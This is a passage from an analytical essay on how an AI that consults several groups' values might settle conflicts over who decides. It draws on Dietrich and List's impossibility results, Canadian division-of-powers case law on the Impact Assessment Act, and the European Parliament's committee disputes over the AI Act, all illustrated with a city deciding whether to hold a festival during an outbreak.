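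The elderly regular also helps only if a public needs unanimity, and Yudkowsky's idea of coherence is looser than that. Suppose that each public has 1,000 members and can act when 90 percent of them agree, and that everyone still accepts that a festival means a crowd. Nobody who belongs to both publics can agree to both of the conflicting decisions, and each public can act with at most 100 members not agreeing. The publics can therefore clash only if they share 200 members or fewer. A larger overlap is quite believable in a city, but it prevents the clash by stopping at least one public from deciding, and the stallholders still need to know whether to buy the meat.

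### Deference, restraint and separate islands

Dietrich and List also prove that the conflict disappears under certain conditions. They state these results for individuals and add that the results extend to subgroups.

Under Theorem 3, it is enough for at least one member, even among millions, to defer to the others by adopting each person's judgment on every proposition in that person's domain. The proof takes her judgments as the group's. They are consistent because one consistent person holds them. They match everyone else's judgments in their own domains because she has adopted those, and they include everything the whole group agrees on because she is part of it.

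Dietrich and List point out that assuming a deferring member exists rules out cases where the others' answers contradict each other, because nobody can adopt all those answers and stay consistent. A stallholder who deferred to both publics would have to accept the festival and reject the crowd, and so would have to deny that the festival draws a crowd. Among people who know that it does, someone in one of the publics has to defer to the other. For example, a cook who accepts the health public's ban on crowds has to stop wanting the festival this weekend.

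Too much deference also causes trouble. If both publics defer to each other's original answers at the same time, they swap positions. The cultural public cancels the festival, and the health public allows a large crowd. These decisions are consistent with each other, but nobody wanted that outcome.

Theorem 4 relies on restraint instead. At least one member must take no view on matters in other people's domains, and the rights must already be consistent. This works well for Lewd and Prude. If Lewd wants to read the book and has no opinion about Prude reading it, he reads it, Prude doesn't, and they no longer share a preference that conflicts with this outcome. But restraint is a strict condition, because the member's judgments have to be compatible with anything the others might decide in their own domains. A cook who wants the festival and takes no position on crowds fails the test if she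 knows that the festival will draw one, since the judgments she accepts already imply a crowd. She would also have to suspend judgment on whether the festival will draw a crowd. The city could then avoid a formal contradiction by taking no official position on whether popular festivals draw crowds.

A suitable rule exists without any restriction on people's attitudes if and only if the domains are disconnected, meaning that no proposition in one person's domain is conditionally dependent on a proposition in another's (Theorem 5). Dietrich and List imagine people who each live on their own Robinson Crusoe island, where decisions about one island have no bearing on the others. They think such cases are rare because almost any realistic group decision involves people whose interaction is likely to connect the questions.

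The word "conditionally" makes the islands harder to find. Whether the hospital opens a new ward and whether the museum stays open late are separate questions unless the city can afford only one of them. Even if everyone's preferences on the two questions are separable, the budget then connects them. A writer in The Spectator who worried about finance in 1931 noticed much the same thing, though without using formal logic.

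Perhaps the trouble comes from forcing people into yes-or-no answers. Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, shows that the paradox survives when members give probabilities and the group has to combine them. Some invented figures for the climate committee show why. Suppose the emissions experts put a at 90 percent, the climate experts put a → b at 90 percent, and everyone puts b at 10 percent. Each half can hold its own figures consistently. But if the committee adopts both experts' figures, a can fail at most 10 percent of the time and a → b at most another 10, so b has to be at least 80 percent likely. Every member thinks it is 10. Herzberg's ways out resemble those of Dietrich and List: exclude the combinations of opinions in which rights could conflict, or avoid agendas on which every two issues depend on each other. (Herzberg published a corrigendum to the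 paper in 2021.)

### Would idealized people give way?

Dietrich and List warn that there is "no guarantee" that anyone in a real group will be deferential or restrained. An AI that consults idealized values might face less of this problem, because the people it consults have had time to become wiser.

Idealization plausibly solves the whole problem for the climate committee, because its two halves disagree about facts. If every member knew what both halves know and reasoned well about it, they would presumably agree on all three propositions, and nobody would need special authority over any of them.

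Liberal rights are harder, but some of the wishes that cause trouble there look like ones people would outgrow. These are preferences about someone else's private business, which economists call meddlesome. Dietrich and List suggest that a group might justifiably overrule even a unanimous judgment if the motives behind it disregard other people's rights, and Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm is plausibly such a motive. Yudkowsky expects Fred to stop wanting Steve dead once Fred feels less hatred, and Lewd has much less to give up than Fred does.

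Idealized people would also have influenced one another as they matured. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) surveys models of group judgment, including some in which members revise their beliefs according to how much they respect each other. This is encouraging, but mutual respect might only bring two people's views closer together, whereas deference in Theorem 3 means adopting the other person's answer completely. Some decisions, such as whether to cancel a festival, have no intermediate answer.

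There is stronger reason not to expect deference in decisions like the festival, where nobody is meddling. The nurse who wants no crowd is thinking of her own ward, and the cook who wants the festival is thinking of his own community's food. Better information and more reflection don't give either of them a reason to stop caring, and may even make Theorem 4 less useful. The theorem requires somebody without an opinion, and people tend to form more opinions about something the longer they think about it.

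The people an AI consults might also have an opinion about who should decide. A wise nurse could want the festival cancelled and still believe that the decision belongs to the communities whose festival it is. She would oppose the festival if the AI asked which outcome she wants, but might support it if the AI asked what the city should do, taking into account who ought to decide. A designer could therefore get the same people to defer much more by asking the broader question.

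The nurse's second answer relies on a view about which decisions are cultural, and the cook's deference to her would rely on a view about which are medical. They could disagree about this indefinitely. Asking specialists to decide which subject each decision belongs to brings back a version of the original paradox. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) studies groups that sort objects into categories and finds a conflict like Sen's between respecting unanimous classifications and letting individuals decide the ones on which they are experts.

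If idealized people do not give way, a group has to weaken somebody's rights or overrule a judgment that everybody shares. For expert rights, Dietrich and List treat the choice as partly a factual question about which rule would get more answers right. For liberal rights, the choice depends on how much one values people's control over their own affairs compared with democratic principles. The city has little choice but to weaken the rights, because the judgment that everybody shares is true.

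Dietrich and List suggest that rights could be conditional, so that a group's authority lapses when it conflicts with another right or with a unanimous judgment. They also cite the theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, who propose that some rights should be easier to override than others, and that this may vary with the context. The city needs this distinction to know which right lapses first. If both publics' rights lapse whenever they conflict, both lapse in the festival case and nobody decides anything.

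## Canada: one main subject per law, and a rule for conflicts

Canada's constitution of 1867 assigns some subjects, such as fisheries and criminal law, to the federal Parliament and others, such as natural resources and local works, to the provinces. Many important laws touch subjects from both groups, so judges have to decide what a law is mainly about before they can say who had the power to make it. If a federal law and a provincial law conflict, and each government had the power to make its law, the federal law prevails.

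Canada's federal and provincial governments answer to different voters. If the approval of an oil sands mine in Alberta is a question about natural resources, voters in Alberta elect the government that decides, whereas voters across Canada do so if it is a question about fish. The Webbs' two parliaments would have shared one electorate, but in Canada, as with an issue-specific base, the subject of a law also determines whose votes count.

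### How judges find the main subject

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023) sets out a two-step method. The first step is characterization, in which judges identify the law's main thrust, or "pith and substance". They look at its purpose, using its text, title and structure as well as parliamentary debates and government papers. They also look at its effects, both the legal changes it makes and the practical consequences of applying it. Their description should be as precise as the law allows, because with a vague one they could easily place the law under a subject on the wrong list.

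After describing what the law is mainly about, courts classify it by matching that description to a listed subject. They are not supposed to consult the lists while describing the law, presumably so that nobody picks a description to suit the answer. If two descriptions are plausible, courts should normally prefer the one under which the law is valid.

A valid law can still have side effects on the other government's subjects. A federal rule protecting salmon might cost a provincial sawmill a lot of money and still be a rule about fisheries.

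Under the "double aspect" doctrine, the federal and provincial governments can regulate the same facts for different reasons. Parliament can regulate a dam to protect fish, and the province can regulate it to manage electricity. Canadian courts therefore classify the laws about the dam rather than the dam itself. The Supreme Court adds that some facts have only one aspect, and that regulating its own aspect doesn't give a government power over the others.

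The rule on conflicts is legally called paramountcy, as *Wait, What!?* (Olszynski, Bankes and Wright, 2023) explains. It applies less often than one might expect. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a by-law restricting pesticides in the town of Hudson, Quebec, although federal law allowed the products. Federal law did not require anyone to spray, so lawn companies could obey both laws by not spraying. *Environmental Federalism at a Crossroads* (Chalifour and Wright, 2026) cites the decision as one of several that leave both levels of government room to protect the environment.

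### One Act, four descriptions

The environment is on neither list, so each government protects it through its own subjects. This worked tolerably while federal reviews were tied to other federal decisions. Under the rules of 1984, a federal department reviewed a project only if it already had a decision to make about it, such as whether to grant a permit. From 2012, the federal government instead listed types of project that could need a review. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 kept this approach and put more emphasis on health, social and economic effects.

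The developer of a listed project had to send a description to a federal agency, which decided whether the project needed a full assessment. If it did, a report set out the likely effects and identified the adverse "effects within federal jurisdiction". These included changes to fish and migratory birds, to the environment in other provinces, and to the health, social or economic conditions of Indigenous peoples. The minister or the cabinet then decided whether those adverse effects were in the public interest. If they were, the project could proceed under federal conditions.

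Alberta's government asked its own Court of Appeal whether Parliament had the power to do this. Such a request is called a reference, and the court gives an opinion without anyone suing anyone. In 2022 four of the five judges said that the Act was unconstitutional. A year later the Supreme Court said the same of its main part, the scheme for listed projects, by five votes to two. (All seven judges accepted a smaller part about projects on federal land or abroad.)

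The two courts produced four descriptions of the scheme:

| Judges | What the scheme was mainly about | Within federal power? |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta majority, 2022 | Subjecting every activity the federal executive chooses to a review of all its effects and to federal approval | No |
| Alberta dissent, 2022 | Planning and gathering information, in cooperation with other governments, to decide whether a project's adverse federal effects are in the public interest | Yes |
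| Supreme Court majority, 2023 | Assessing and regulating listed projects to reduce their environmental, health, social and economic harm | No |
| Supreme Court dissent, 2023 | Assessing projects' effects on federal concerns such as fisheries, and restricting projects to prevent significant harm to those concerns unless the public interest justifies it | Yes |

Someone who knew no Canadian law could probably fill in the last column from the middle one. The judges had all read the same Act, but those who rejected the scheme described it as regulating projects, while those who upheld it described it as regulating federal effects.

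Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, reasoned that the agency had to consider an open-ended list of factors in deciding whether to require an assessment. Only two were tied to federal subjects, and the Act didn't give those two more weight. At the final stage, the minister also had to consider matters well outside federal power, so a decision about whether harm to fish was acceptable could become a decision about whether the mine was a good idea. He also found the definition of federal effects too broad because it covered harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and environmental effects of every kind in other provinces.

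Justices Andromache Karakatsanis and Mahmud Jamal replied that harm to fish is rarely, if ever, in the public interest by itself. It can be worth accepting only for a project's other benefits, such as jobs and tax revenue, so whoever makes that decision has to consider them. A federal minister confined to federal subjects, they said, would be deciding "in a partially blind manner". They also saw no reason why a minister who may count a mine's economic benefits may not count its contribution to sustainable development.

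Wagner illustrated his position with a mine that harms a fishery. In his view, a minister who approves the mine with conditions to protect the fish is still making a decision about fish, but one who refuses because the mine as a whole would hinder sustainability is using the harm to fish as grounds for a decision about the whole mine. Olszynski and colleagues think this is backward. Federal fisheries law already prohibits the destruction of fish habitat, and no minister has to grant an exception, so a refusal ought to be the easiest decision to justify. (Two of the three had represented environmental and medical groups in the case.) Olszynski and colleagues also ask about a project that harms fish, birds and navigable rivers all at once. The more federal effects a project has, the more reasonable it seems to judge it as a whole.

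The dissenters make a strong argument that a government can't decide whether a loss in its own area is worth accepting without knowing what everyone else would gain. But a government that may weigh everything can take over other people's decisions whenever it finds a small effect in its own area. Wagner let the federal government weigh everything only where it has power over the activity itself, such as a railway that crosses provinces. Where its power covers only a resource the activity affects, such as fish near a provincial mine, its decision has to stay focused on that resource. This limits federal power, but it also keeps the minister from fully considering what others would gain in the cases where the two governments are most likely to disagree.

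### A narrower label, and two rounds of amendments

Two years earlier, Wagner had written the main opinion upholding a federal carbon pricing law. Judges had also disagreed about that law's main subject. The Alberta Court of Appeal said it regulated greenhouse gas emissions. Federal power over emissions in general could reach into home heating, building codes and public transport, which the provinces mostly run. The Supreme Court's majority described the law more narrowly, as setting minimum national standards for carbon pricing. It accepted those standards as a matter of "national concern", which falls under a residual federal power. The provinces kept their other ways of cutting emissions.

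In 2021 the court upheld the federal law because it described the law's subject narrowly. In 2023 the dissenters also proposed a narrow description, but the majority rejected it. Chalifour and Wright think the court went from wanting both governments to be able to act to being suspicious of broad definitions. Chalifour (2026) argues in *Missing the Forest for the Trees* that the majority read the definitions too literally. Alberta's own environmental statute defines "environment" very broadly, and nobody takes this to mean that the province regulates everything the definition covers.

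A less troubling explanation is that the judges applied the same method to two differently drafted laws. The carbon-pricing law did one fairly specific thing, while the 2019 Act let ministers consider a long list of unranked factors. If so, Parliament could fix the problem with better drafting.

Parliament tried to fix the Impact Assessment Act in 2024 by reducing the number of factors at the decision stage to three and changing some references from any change to "non-negligible" adverse changes. Chalifour and Wright say many of the amendments went further than the Supreme Court required. Alberta nevertheless referred the amended Act to its Court of Appeal in November 2024, and on 9 October 2026 the court found it unconstitutional again, by four to one. As The Canadian Press reported in *Alberta Court of Appeal says Ottawa’s Impact Assessment Act is still unconstitutional* (2026), the majority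 thought the federal government could still stop a provincial project because of the smallest federal effect. The majority also feared a narrow federal concern might become a pretext for a wide inquiry into provincial matters.

The federal government decided not to appeal and says it will amend the Act again. In *‘No new pipelines’ law defeated*, the Government of Alberta (2026) expects this to end all federal interference with infrastructure projects inside a province, which is more than the Supreme Court asked for in 2023. David Wright, the law professor who co-wrote both commentaries, told CBA National Magazine in *‘An abdication of constitutional authority’* (2026) that the government had traded long-term legal certainty for short-term political convenience. Alexandria Pike, a lawyer who speaks for the Canadian Bar Association's environmental section, doubted that the decision would bring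 an immediate wave of challenges.

### The festival under a priority rule

Suppose the city with the outbreak adopts a Canadian-style rule and gives its health public precedence over the economic and cultural publics. A panel sorts each decision by its main subject.

Legally, an order cancelling the festival only withdraws a trading licence. But the panel would also read the minutes, which are all about the outbreak, and note that the practical effect is to keep a large crowd from gathering. It would classify the order as infection control, whatever the heading on the form. Looking at purpose and effects gives some protection against people who relabel a decision to suit themselves.

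Suppose the city confirms the licence instead. Its purpose is to let stallholders earn a living, which the panel would reasonably call trade. So "no" is a health measure and "yes" is a trade measure, and the question of whether the festival should go ahead has no subject until someone answers it. This works for Canadian judges because they usually classify laws that a legislature has already passed. But an AI with issue-specific bases has to know whose values to consult before it reaches an answer.

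The AI also can't easily classify its decision by purpose. Debates and committee papers can show a parliament's purpose, but the AI's purpose in cancelling or allowing the festival depends on whose values it is serving, which the classification was supposed to determine. The AI could classify the decision by what prompted it, in this case the outbreak, but then a decision about the same festival on the same weekend would go to the economic public if a stallholder's complaint about lost income had prompted it.

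The city could avoid this by letting each public answer from its own point of view and applying precedence afterwards, much as Canadian courts do with the double aspect doctrine and paramountcy. Under the priority rule, classification would then determine which publics may answer and for what reasons, and precedence would determine whose answer stands when two publics entitled to answer disagree.

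If health takes priority, the festival is cancelled, and most of the dispute shifts to which decisions count as health decisions. Members of the health public who dislike loud music could cite a few extra colds to claim control over every festival in the city, which is close to what the Alberta judges feared from the federal government. If the city responds by letting the health public consider only infection, its members will nearly always say no, because cancelling a crowded event almost always reduces infection. If the city lets them consider income and tradition as well, a group made up mostly of patients and hospital staff will decide what a weekend's trade is worth to the stallholders.

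A threshold might help. For example, the city could give health precedence only if an event is likely to put at least 20 people in hospital. Organisers could then plan ahead, but they could also avoid the rule by holding three smaller festivals, each likely to put eight people in hospital. Whoever set the threshold would also be deciding how much illness a festival is worth. The word "non-negligible" in the amended Canadian Act leaves much the same choice to whoever applies it.

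Which decision prevails can depend on how the city words the licence. Suppose the economic public ranks above the health public and has licensed the festival, but the health public has banned it. If the licence only gives permission, the organisers can obey both publics by not holding the festival, as the lawn companies in Hudson could by not spraying, so the ban stands even though the health public ranks lower. But Canadian courts can also find a conflict where a provincial law frustrates the purpose of a federal one. So if the economic public decided that the festival should actually take place, the ban would have to give way.

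### Whether the description decides everything

Defenders of priority rules can point out that most laws never cause this trouble. No province challenged the assessment law of 2012, and even in 2023 the judges agreed on a good deal, including that both governments can assess projects. Disputes that reach a supreme court are unusually hard, so counting split decisions makes the method look less predictable than it is for ordinary laws. This defence is weaker for a city AI, which would regularly make decisions like the one about the festival. Canada's record on large projects is not reassuring either, because seven years after Parliament passed the Act, a mining company still doesn't know what the federal review will finally cover.

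A priority rule also gives one body the final decision. If the health public cancels the festival and the outbreak turns out to be mild, the stallholders know who to blame. Responsibility is harder to trace when several bodies share a decision, as committees of the European Parliament did with the EU's AI Act. This advantage is somewhat weaker when two governments regulate different aspects of the same activity, since each can blame the other for a cancelled mine, but paramountcy still settles which law applies in a direct conflict.

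The best argument for the Canadian system is probably that its judges publish their reasons. Wagner had to explain why he described the scheme as he did, and two colleagues published a rival description in the same judgment, so Parliament knew roughly what to change. An AI could similarly write down its description of a decision and the best alternative before acting, and ask a person to review the case whenever the two would lead to different publics. This would send the festival to review, but it might also send half of what the city does in a week, and the reviewers would then be the ones governing the city.

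Publishing reasons does not answer the objection that a judge's description of a law settles the outcome. Judges may put the lists aside during characterization, but they still know what is on them. Researchers have measured how far judges' politics affect similar rulings on American ballot measures. The rule that judges should prefer a description under which the law is valid could have limited their discretion, but it didn't decide the 2023 case because the majority thought the text plainly went beyond federal power.

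Legislators also write laws with classification in mind. Olszynski and colleagues explain that in 2023 the federal government planned to use its power over criminal law to make new rules on emissions from electricity, oil and gas. The courts interpret that power broadly enough to cover bans on tobacco advertising and limits on the use of genetic information. A government that can't regulate a power station as part of the environment may therefore be able to regulate it by prohibiting something the station does. This isn't dishonest, and both descriptions may be accurate, but it lets a government with skilled drafters move a question from one public to another.

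Canada limits this by having someone other than the drafter judge the description. An AI that both describes its decisions and carries them out would have no such check.

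## The European Union's AI Act: shared committees and overlapping sector laws

Canadian courts ask what a law is mainly about, but the European Parliament can avoid that question by giving one proposal to several committees at once. It did this with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which has strict rules for uses as different as marking exams, identifying people by their faces and finding tumours on a scan. The committees spent most of 2021 arguing about which of them should lead the work before they could share it. A similar argument about products reached a critical point in 2026, because an AI system inside a scanner or a forklift truck can fall under both the AI Act and an older law on that type of product.

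### Five committees and one proposal

The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. In the Parliament, a lead committee reviews the draft and proposes amendments before all the members vote. An annex to the Parliament's rules lists the subjects that belong to each committee, so the Parliament already has something like a partition of decisions by subject.

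The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In June the Parliament gave it to the internal-market committee, and four other committees objected. The internal-market committee's minutes, the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), set out what each committee wanted and what it got:

| Committee | What it wanted | Committee chairs' proposal, 8 October | Final decision, 1 December |
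|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market | To lead alone | Joint lead | Joint lead |
| Civil liberties | Joint lead | Shared say on some provisions | Joint lead |
| Legal affairs | To take over the lead | Joint lead | Exclusive say on some provisions, shared on others |
| Industry | To take over the lead | Exclusive say on some provisions, shared on others | Exclusive say on some provisions, shared on others |
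| Culture | An associated role | Shared say on some provisions | Shared say on some provisions |

The Conference of Presidents, which consists of the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups, made the final decision. It had the same draft and list of subjects as the committee chairs, yet in less than eight weeks legal affairs went from joint leader to a lesser role, and civil liberties went from a lesser role to joint leader. The minutes give no reason for the switch. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) had already reported in mid-October that the chairs' proposal seemed to be reviving the dispute.

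The AI Act could reasonably have gone to more than one parliamentary committee, because it puts legal duties on companies, restricts how the police may use facial recognition, and sets common rules for selling products across Europe, and each of these subjects belongs to a different committee. Seven committees were involved, and the one for the environment and public health had only an advisory role (European Parliament, 2022), even though protecting health is one of the Act's stated aims.

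The committees that missed out on the lead received particular articles instead. Taylor Wessing's *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024), a law firm's guide to the settlement, lists them by their numbers in the final law:

- Legal affairs took the information that suppliers must give to organisations using high-risk systems (Article 13), human oversight (14), transparency rules for certain systems and general-purpose models (50), and codes of conduct (95).
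- Industry took accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15), and help for small firms and start-ups (62).
- Culture had a share in the rules on which systems count as high-risk (6).

Under the rules of the time (European Parliament, 2023), the lead committees had to accept another committee's amendments without a vote on subjects where that committee had exclusive say. On shared subjects, the lead committees could reject an amendment, but the other committee could then take it to the full Parliament, which a purely advisory committee could not do.

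Human oversight and accuracy are hard to split between committees, because the more mistakes a system makes, the more closely somebody has to watch it. Suppose the industry committee had relaxed the accuracy rules, trusting human supervisors to catch the errors, while the legal affairs committee had relaxed the supervision rules, trusting the systems to be accurate. Both changes would have gone into the report without a vote, and hospitals could have ended up with unreliable software that nobody was checking. Parliament's rules did require the committees to try to agree, and the full Parliament could still amend the result. An AI with a separate public for each subject would need a similar final vote, and if everyone took part, that vote would amount to a single base for all decisions.

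### Voting as one committee

The two lead committees worked on the rest of the Act jointly instead of dividing it. Each appointed a rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report, and the two rapporteurs had to produce a single draft, which both committees debated and voted on together. Neither committee could use a lead committee's powers alone, so neither could decide by itself to open negotiations with the Council.

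Mańko (2024), in *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*, explains how the Parliament changed this system in July 2024. Two or three committees can now lead jointly if none has the stronger claim, and for working out majorities they count as a single committee. If one committee has 75 members and the other has 50, a majority of the combined 125 is 63, and 63 members of the larger committee can win even if all 50 members of the smaller one vote against them. The smaller committee therefore has no veto. It does get a rapporteur, a turn at chairing the meetings, and votes that count whenever the larger committee is divided. (It usually will be, since members also belong to political groups that cut across the committees.)

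The reform abolished committees' exclusive say. In return, advisory committees can now take their rejected amendments to the full Parliament. A committee or political group has two weeks to challenge the choice of lead committee, after which it is final. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) had used the AI Act as its example of the delays that such rules should prevent.

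Five committees wanted a substantial role in the AI Act, which would now be too many for the joint procedure. As a last resort, the group leaders can propose a temporary committee, drawn mainly from the members of the committees concerned. All other committees then cannot even give an opinion.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Parliament's committees argued again about who should lead. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, reported on 17 December that the internal-market and civil-liberties committees would lead jointly, as before. The decision came about four weeks after the Commission's proposal, compared with 32 weeks in 2021.

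The committees adopted their report on 18 March 2026. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* gives the combined vote as 101 in favour and 9 against, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) includes opinions from the culture and legal affairs committees and a letter from the transport committee. The industry committee, which had an exclusive say over accuracy in 2021, contributed no opinion.

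### Two lists of products

By then the main dispute was about Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU safety laws for various products. Software that helps keep one of these products safe is high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess the product's safety. The annex's two sections work differently.

Medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft are in Section A, so their manufacturers must follow both the product law and the AI Act's own requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Aircraft are in Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. EU lawmakers are supposed to build matching requirements into the product law instead, leaving manufacturers one main law to follow. Moving a product from Section A to Section B therefore changes which law contains its AI rules and who writes the details, but in principle it should not change how safe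 the product has to be.

The final version of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give protection consistent with the AI Act's. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The other four product groups stayed in Section A. For these, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where the product law already protects people at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

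The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* says the Commission will settle these overlaps through implementing acts. The published law provides for delegated acts instead, which either the Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within three months (either can extend this period by another three). The Parliament has no such veto over implementing acts.

The amendments also changed the definition of a "safety component", which largely determines how AI systems are classified. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the company supplying the AI determines that purpose. Functions that only assist the user or improve performance do not count. But the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger someone, so a forklift manufacturer could not exclude a collision detector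 just by describing it as driver assistance.

### What each side wanted from the lists

The negotiators had discussed exempting all five groups of products but exempted only machinery. Markeviciute, writing from a pro-business point of view in *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, calls this exemption far more modest than expected. She adds that some governments blamed Germany for not cooperating in time.

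Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance and got most of what they wanted. Their AI rules will be in a law they already have to follow, so they won't have to work out how two sets of requirements fit together. Until that law has its own technical standards for AI, they can rely on those written for the AI Act.

Medical-device makers wanted the same treatment. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), had argued from the start for putting the AI requirements into the laws on medical devices, and was disappointed that its members would remain under parallel requirements. It got a postponement it had asked for. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products will now apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. MedTech Europe plans to raise the question again during the current revision of the device laws.

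The trade unions wanted machinery to stay in Section A, and Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue for this on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI itself. The AI Act has binding rules on data, cybersecurity and quality management, but the Machinery Regulation does not yet have equivalent rules for AI. Ståhl and Romani also point out that the Act already let companies avoid duplicate paperwork, for example by adding AI risks to their existing risk assessments.

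Their complaint that workers will have to wait until 2028 is less convincing, because the same amendments postponed the AI Act's requirements for Section A products until 2 August 2028. A forklift that had stayed in Section A would not have had to meet them any sooner. Their argument about what the Commission will write is stronger. Nobody knows yet how closely the new machinery rules will follow the old ones, and the Commission might be late. If it misses its deadline on medical devices, manufacturers will have to follow both laws in full. A delay on machinery could instead leave manufacturers with no AI-specific requirements to follow, and workers would bear the risk.

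If both sections led to equal protection, workers would hardly care which one a product was in. Manufacturers can reply that they only ever objected to duplicated work. The unions evidently expect the protection to change too, and they have some reason to distrust the forum.

In 2021, the European Parliament's employment committee asked to share the decision on the Machinery Regulation. According to the Parliament's minutes, *Protokol* (2021), the internal-market committee's chair replied that the request did not seem justified because the proposal had no provisions on occupational health and safety. The employment committee wrote three letters and ended up with an advisory opinion. The proposal was about the sale of machines, but people operate many of those machines at work and can be injured by badly designed ones.

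The employment committee did not contribute an opinion on the Digital Omnibus either. When the Parliament chose the committees for it in December 2025, the proposal's title mentioned only the AI Act and a law on civil aviation. The final law also amends the Machinery Regulation, which shows that a proposal can gain a new subject after its committees have been chosen. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German organisation that works on occupational safety in technical standards, says negotiators introduced the machinery change at short notice and argued about it for a long time.

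### The price of deciding together

The committees held their first joint meeting on the AI Act on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission proposed it. The dispute over leadership had taken up nearly a fifth of the time between the proposal and the Act's entry into force in August 2024. It probably delayed the Act by less than that, since national governments could negotiate among themselves in the meantime.

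Most of this delay came from settling who should decide. In 2026 the joint committees moved quite quickly once they knew who was leading. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported on 16 January that they had only just appointed their rapporteurs, one of whom said he would not act hastily, but they adopted their report two months later. The next delay was also about classification. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in late April but reached a deal on 7 May, a delay that Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes to disagreement over Annex I.

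The Parliament and the Council could each veto that deal, but no committee could. If the two bodies failed to agree, the existing law would stay in place. Four of the five product groups stayed in Section A.

Existing law does not have to favour inaction, however, and whoever writes a deadline into a law also decides which side will later have to hurry. The AI Act's rules were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems that are not part of a product, such as software for marking exams. Anyone happy with those rules could wait, while anyone who wanted a postponement needed a new law before then. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

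The choice of committees shows a similar preference for existing arrangements. MLex's *EU Parliament plans to use same committees on digital changes* reported that the Parliament meant to give amendments to its digital laws to the committees that had worked on the originals. This sensibly saves time, and it probably helps to have people who remember why an article says what it does. But the committee chairs had recommended a different pair of committees in 2021, and the close, unexplained decision made that year also settled who led the work in 2026.

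Other disputes in the minutes look more like bargaining than classification. The culture committee asked to lead jointly on a law about online political advertising, partly because some political advertisements appear on television or in newspapers. It also assured the internal-market committee that its planned report on video games would treat them as a sport. The industry committee, which led on a law about digital identity, first offered the internal-market committee two provisions on accessibility. After several letters, the internal-market committee also got an exclusive say on mutual recognition and a shared say on digital wallets.

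This bargaining is defensible because it gets results and because the political groups can replace the leaders who make the final decision. The groups also sit in a single assembly whose members all vote on the final text, so members of a committee that loses the lead still vote on the law. Publics made up of different people would have neither common leaders nor a common final vote. Cole's joint congress had the same gap, since he left its membership to be worked out in practice.

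### The festival in a joint committee

Suppose the city gives the festival decision to a joint committee of its health, economic and cultural publics. An AI that consults models of people could hold the meeting in an instant, but arguing over who belongs on the committee might take longer. Even the Parliament's two-week period for challenges would end after the festival. The city therefore has to settle the membership before anyone knows what the next outbreak or festival will be like. If it copies the Parliament's limit of three, these publics fill every place, and the passengers on the crowded buses can only give an opinion.

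The city also has to decide how to count the votes. If each public has one vote, the festival still goes ahead. If the publics vote as a single body, as the Parliament's committees do, the result depends on how many people are in each. Suppose the health public has 6,000 members, the cultural public 4,000 and the economic public 500, with nobody in two publics and each public voting unanimously. The festival loses by 6,000 votes to 4,500. If the city had counted people as "most at risk" from the age of 75 instead of 70, the health public would have had only 4,000 members and the festival would have won by 500 votes. Nobody's opinion or health would have changed, but the 2,000 people aged 70 to 74 would have lost their say in a decision that might put some of them in hospital.

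A joint committee has one clear advantage over a rule that lets a single public decide, because its members can change the proposal. The health public might accept half as many stalls, spread across a large park. The stallholders might accept a postponement if the city paid for the food they had already bought. In the EU, medical-device makers did not get the exemption they wanted, but they got an extra year to prepare. Such compromises are possible only if the committee can do more than approve or reject a proposal. To reimburse the stallholders, it would need some control over the city's money.

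How willing each side is to compromise depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the committee needs every public's consent, the stallholders can wait, because their existing licence stays in force. If the city made a rule that any serious outbreak suspends all festival licences until the joint committee renews them, the stallholders would have to make the offers. Both rules formally treat the publics equally, but the choice between them could easily decide whether the festival happens.

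The city could also borrow the idea behind Section B and put infection rules into the trading licences. The economic public would write them, on condition that they gave people as much protection as the health public's own rules. Stallholders would benefit from having one set of rules and one inspector, and the approach might work well for handwashing and the spacing of tables. It would be much harder to apply to the decision whether to hold the festival at all, because someone would have to judge whether a well-spaced festival protects people as much as no festival. In the EU, the Commission makes such judgements about overlapping product laws, and the Parliament or the Council can block them. In the city, the AI would probably make them, so the health public would need a similar power to object, with much less time to use it than the EU's three months.

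## Votes weighted by what each person has at stake

The joint committee's decision on the festival depended on whether people aged 70 to 74 counted as "most at risk". Stockholm had a similar problem in 2006, when the city held a referendum on a permanent congestion charge and about 53 percent voted in favour. Many people from outside the city would also have to pay, so 14 surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, in which about 60 percent voted against. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013) reports that about 52.5 percent of all the votes combined were against. The charge became permanent in 2007.

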